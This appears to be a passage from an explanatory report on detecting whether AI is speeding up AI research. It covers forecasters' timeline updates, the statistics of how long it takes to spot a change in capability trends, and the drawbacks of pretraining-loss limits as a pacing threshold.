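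The threshold also concerns the cause of the acceleration, which cannot be determined from capability scores alone because they would rise in the same way if Anthropic had bought more computers. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess to calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters in the group then moved their expected date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

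**How long detection takes.** Suppose the old trend doubles every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, and the pace suddenly doubles. The evaluator knows the old trend and the date of the change, and a new AI comes out every two months. If each log horizon has an error with standard deviation $s$, measured in doublings, the estimated change in the growth rate has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

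where $t_i$ is the time in years from the change to the $i$-th new AI. A margin of a factor of 2 in both directions corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.5. After six months and three AIs, the change is then 2.1 standard errors from zero, and after a year it is more than 5. The interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider and corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.93. With errors that large, the change is only 1.1 standard errors from zero after six months and 2.9 after a year.

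Real detection would usually be slower, because nobody knows the date of the change beforehand and the old trend is uncertain. Errors shared by all the AIs would partly cancel, which would make detection faster. A company that needs several months to prepare its response can't wait for the result to become statistically clear. It would have to act on a moderate probability of acceleration, or set the threshold low enough to leave time to prepare.

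A limit on the level of capability avoids some of these problems because an evaluator can check it without fitting a trend. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their AIs well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

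Pretraining loss measures how badly an AI predicts text after its initial training, using the average negative log probability it gives to each successive piece of text. On text kept out of training, this is a held-out log score for the AI itself. It doesn't require timing people on tasks, and the 16-hour limit does not apply. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast an AI's strength after pretraining, but he lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

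The loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. If improvements in reinforcement learning caused the next acceleration, time horizons could grow much faster than forecast while the loss curve followed its old trend and passed every check against that trend.
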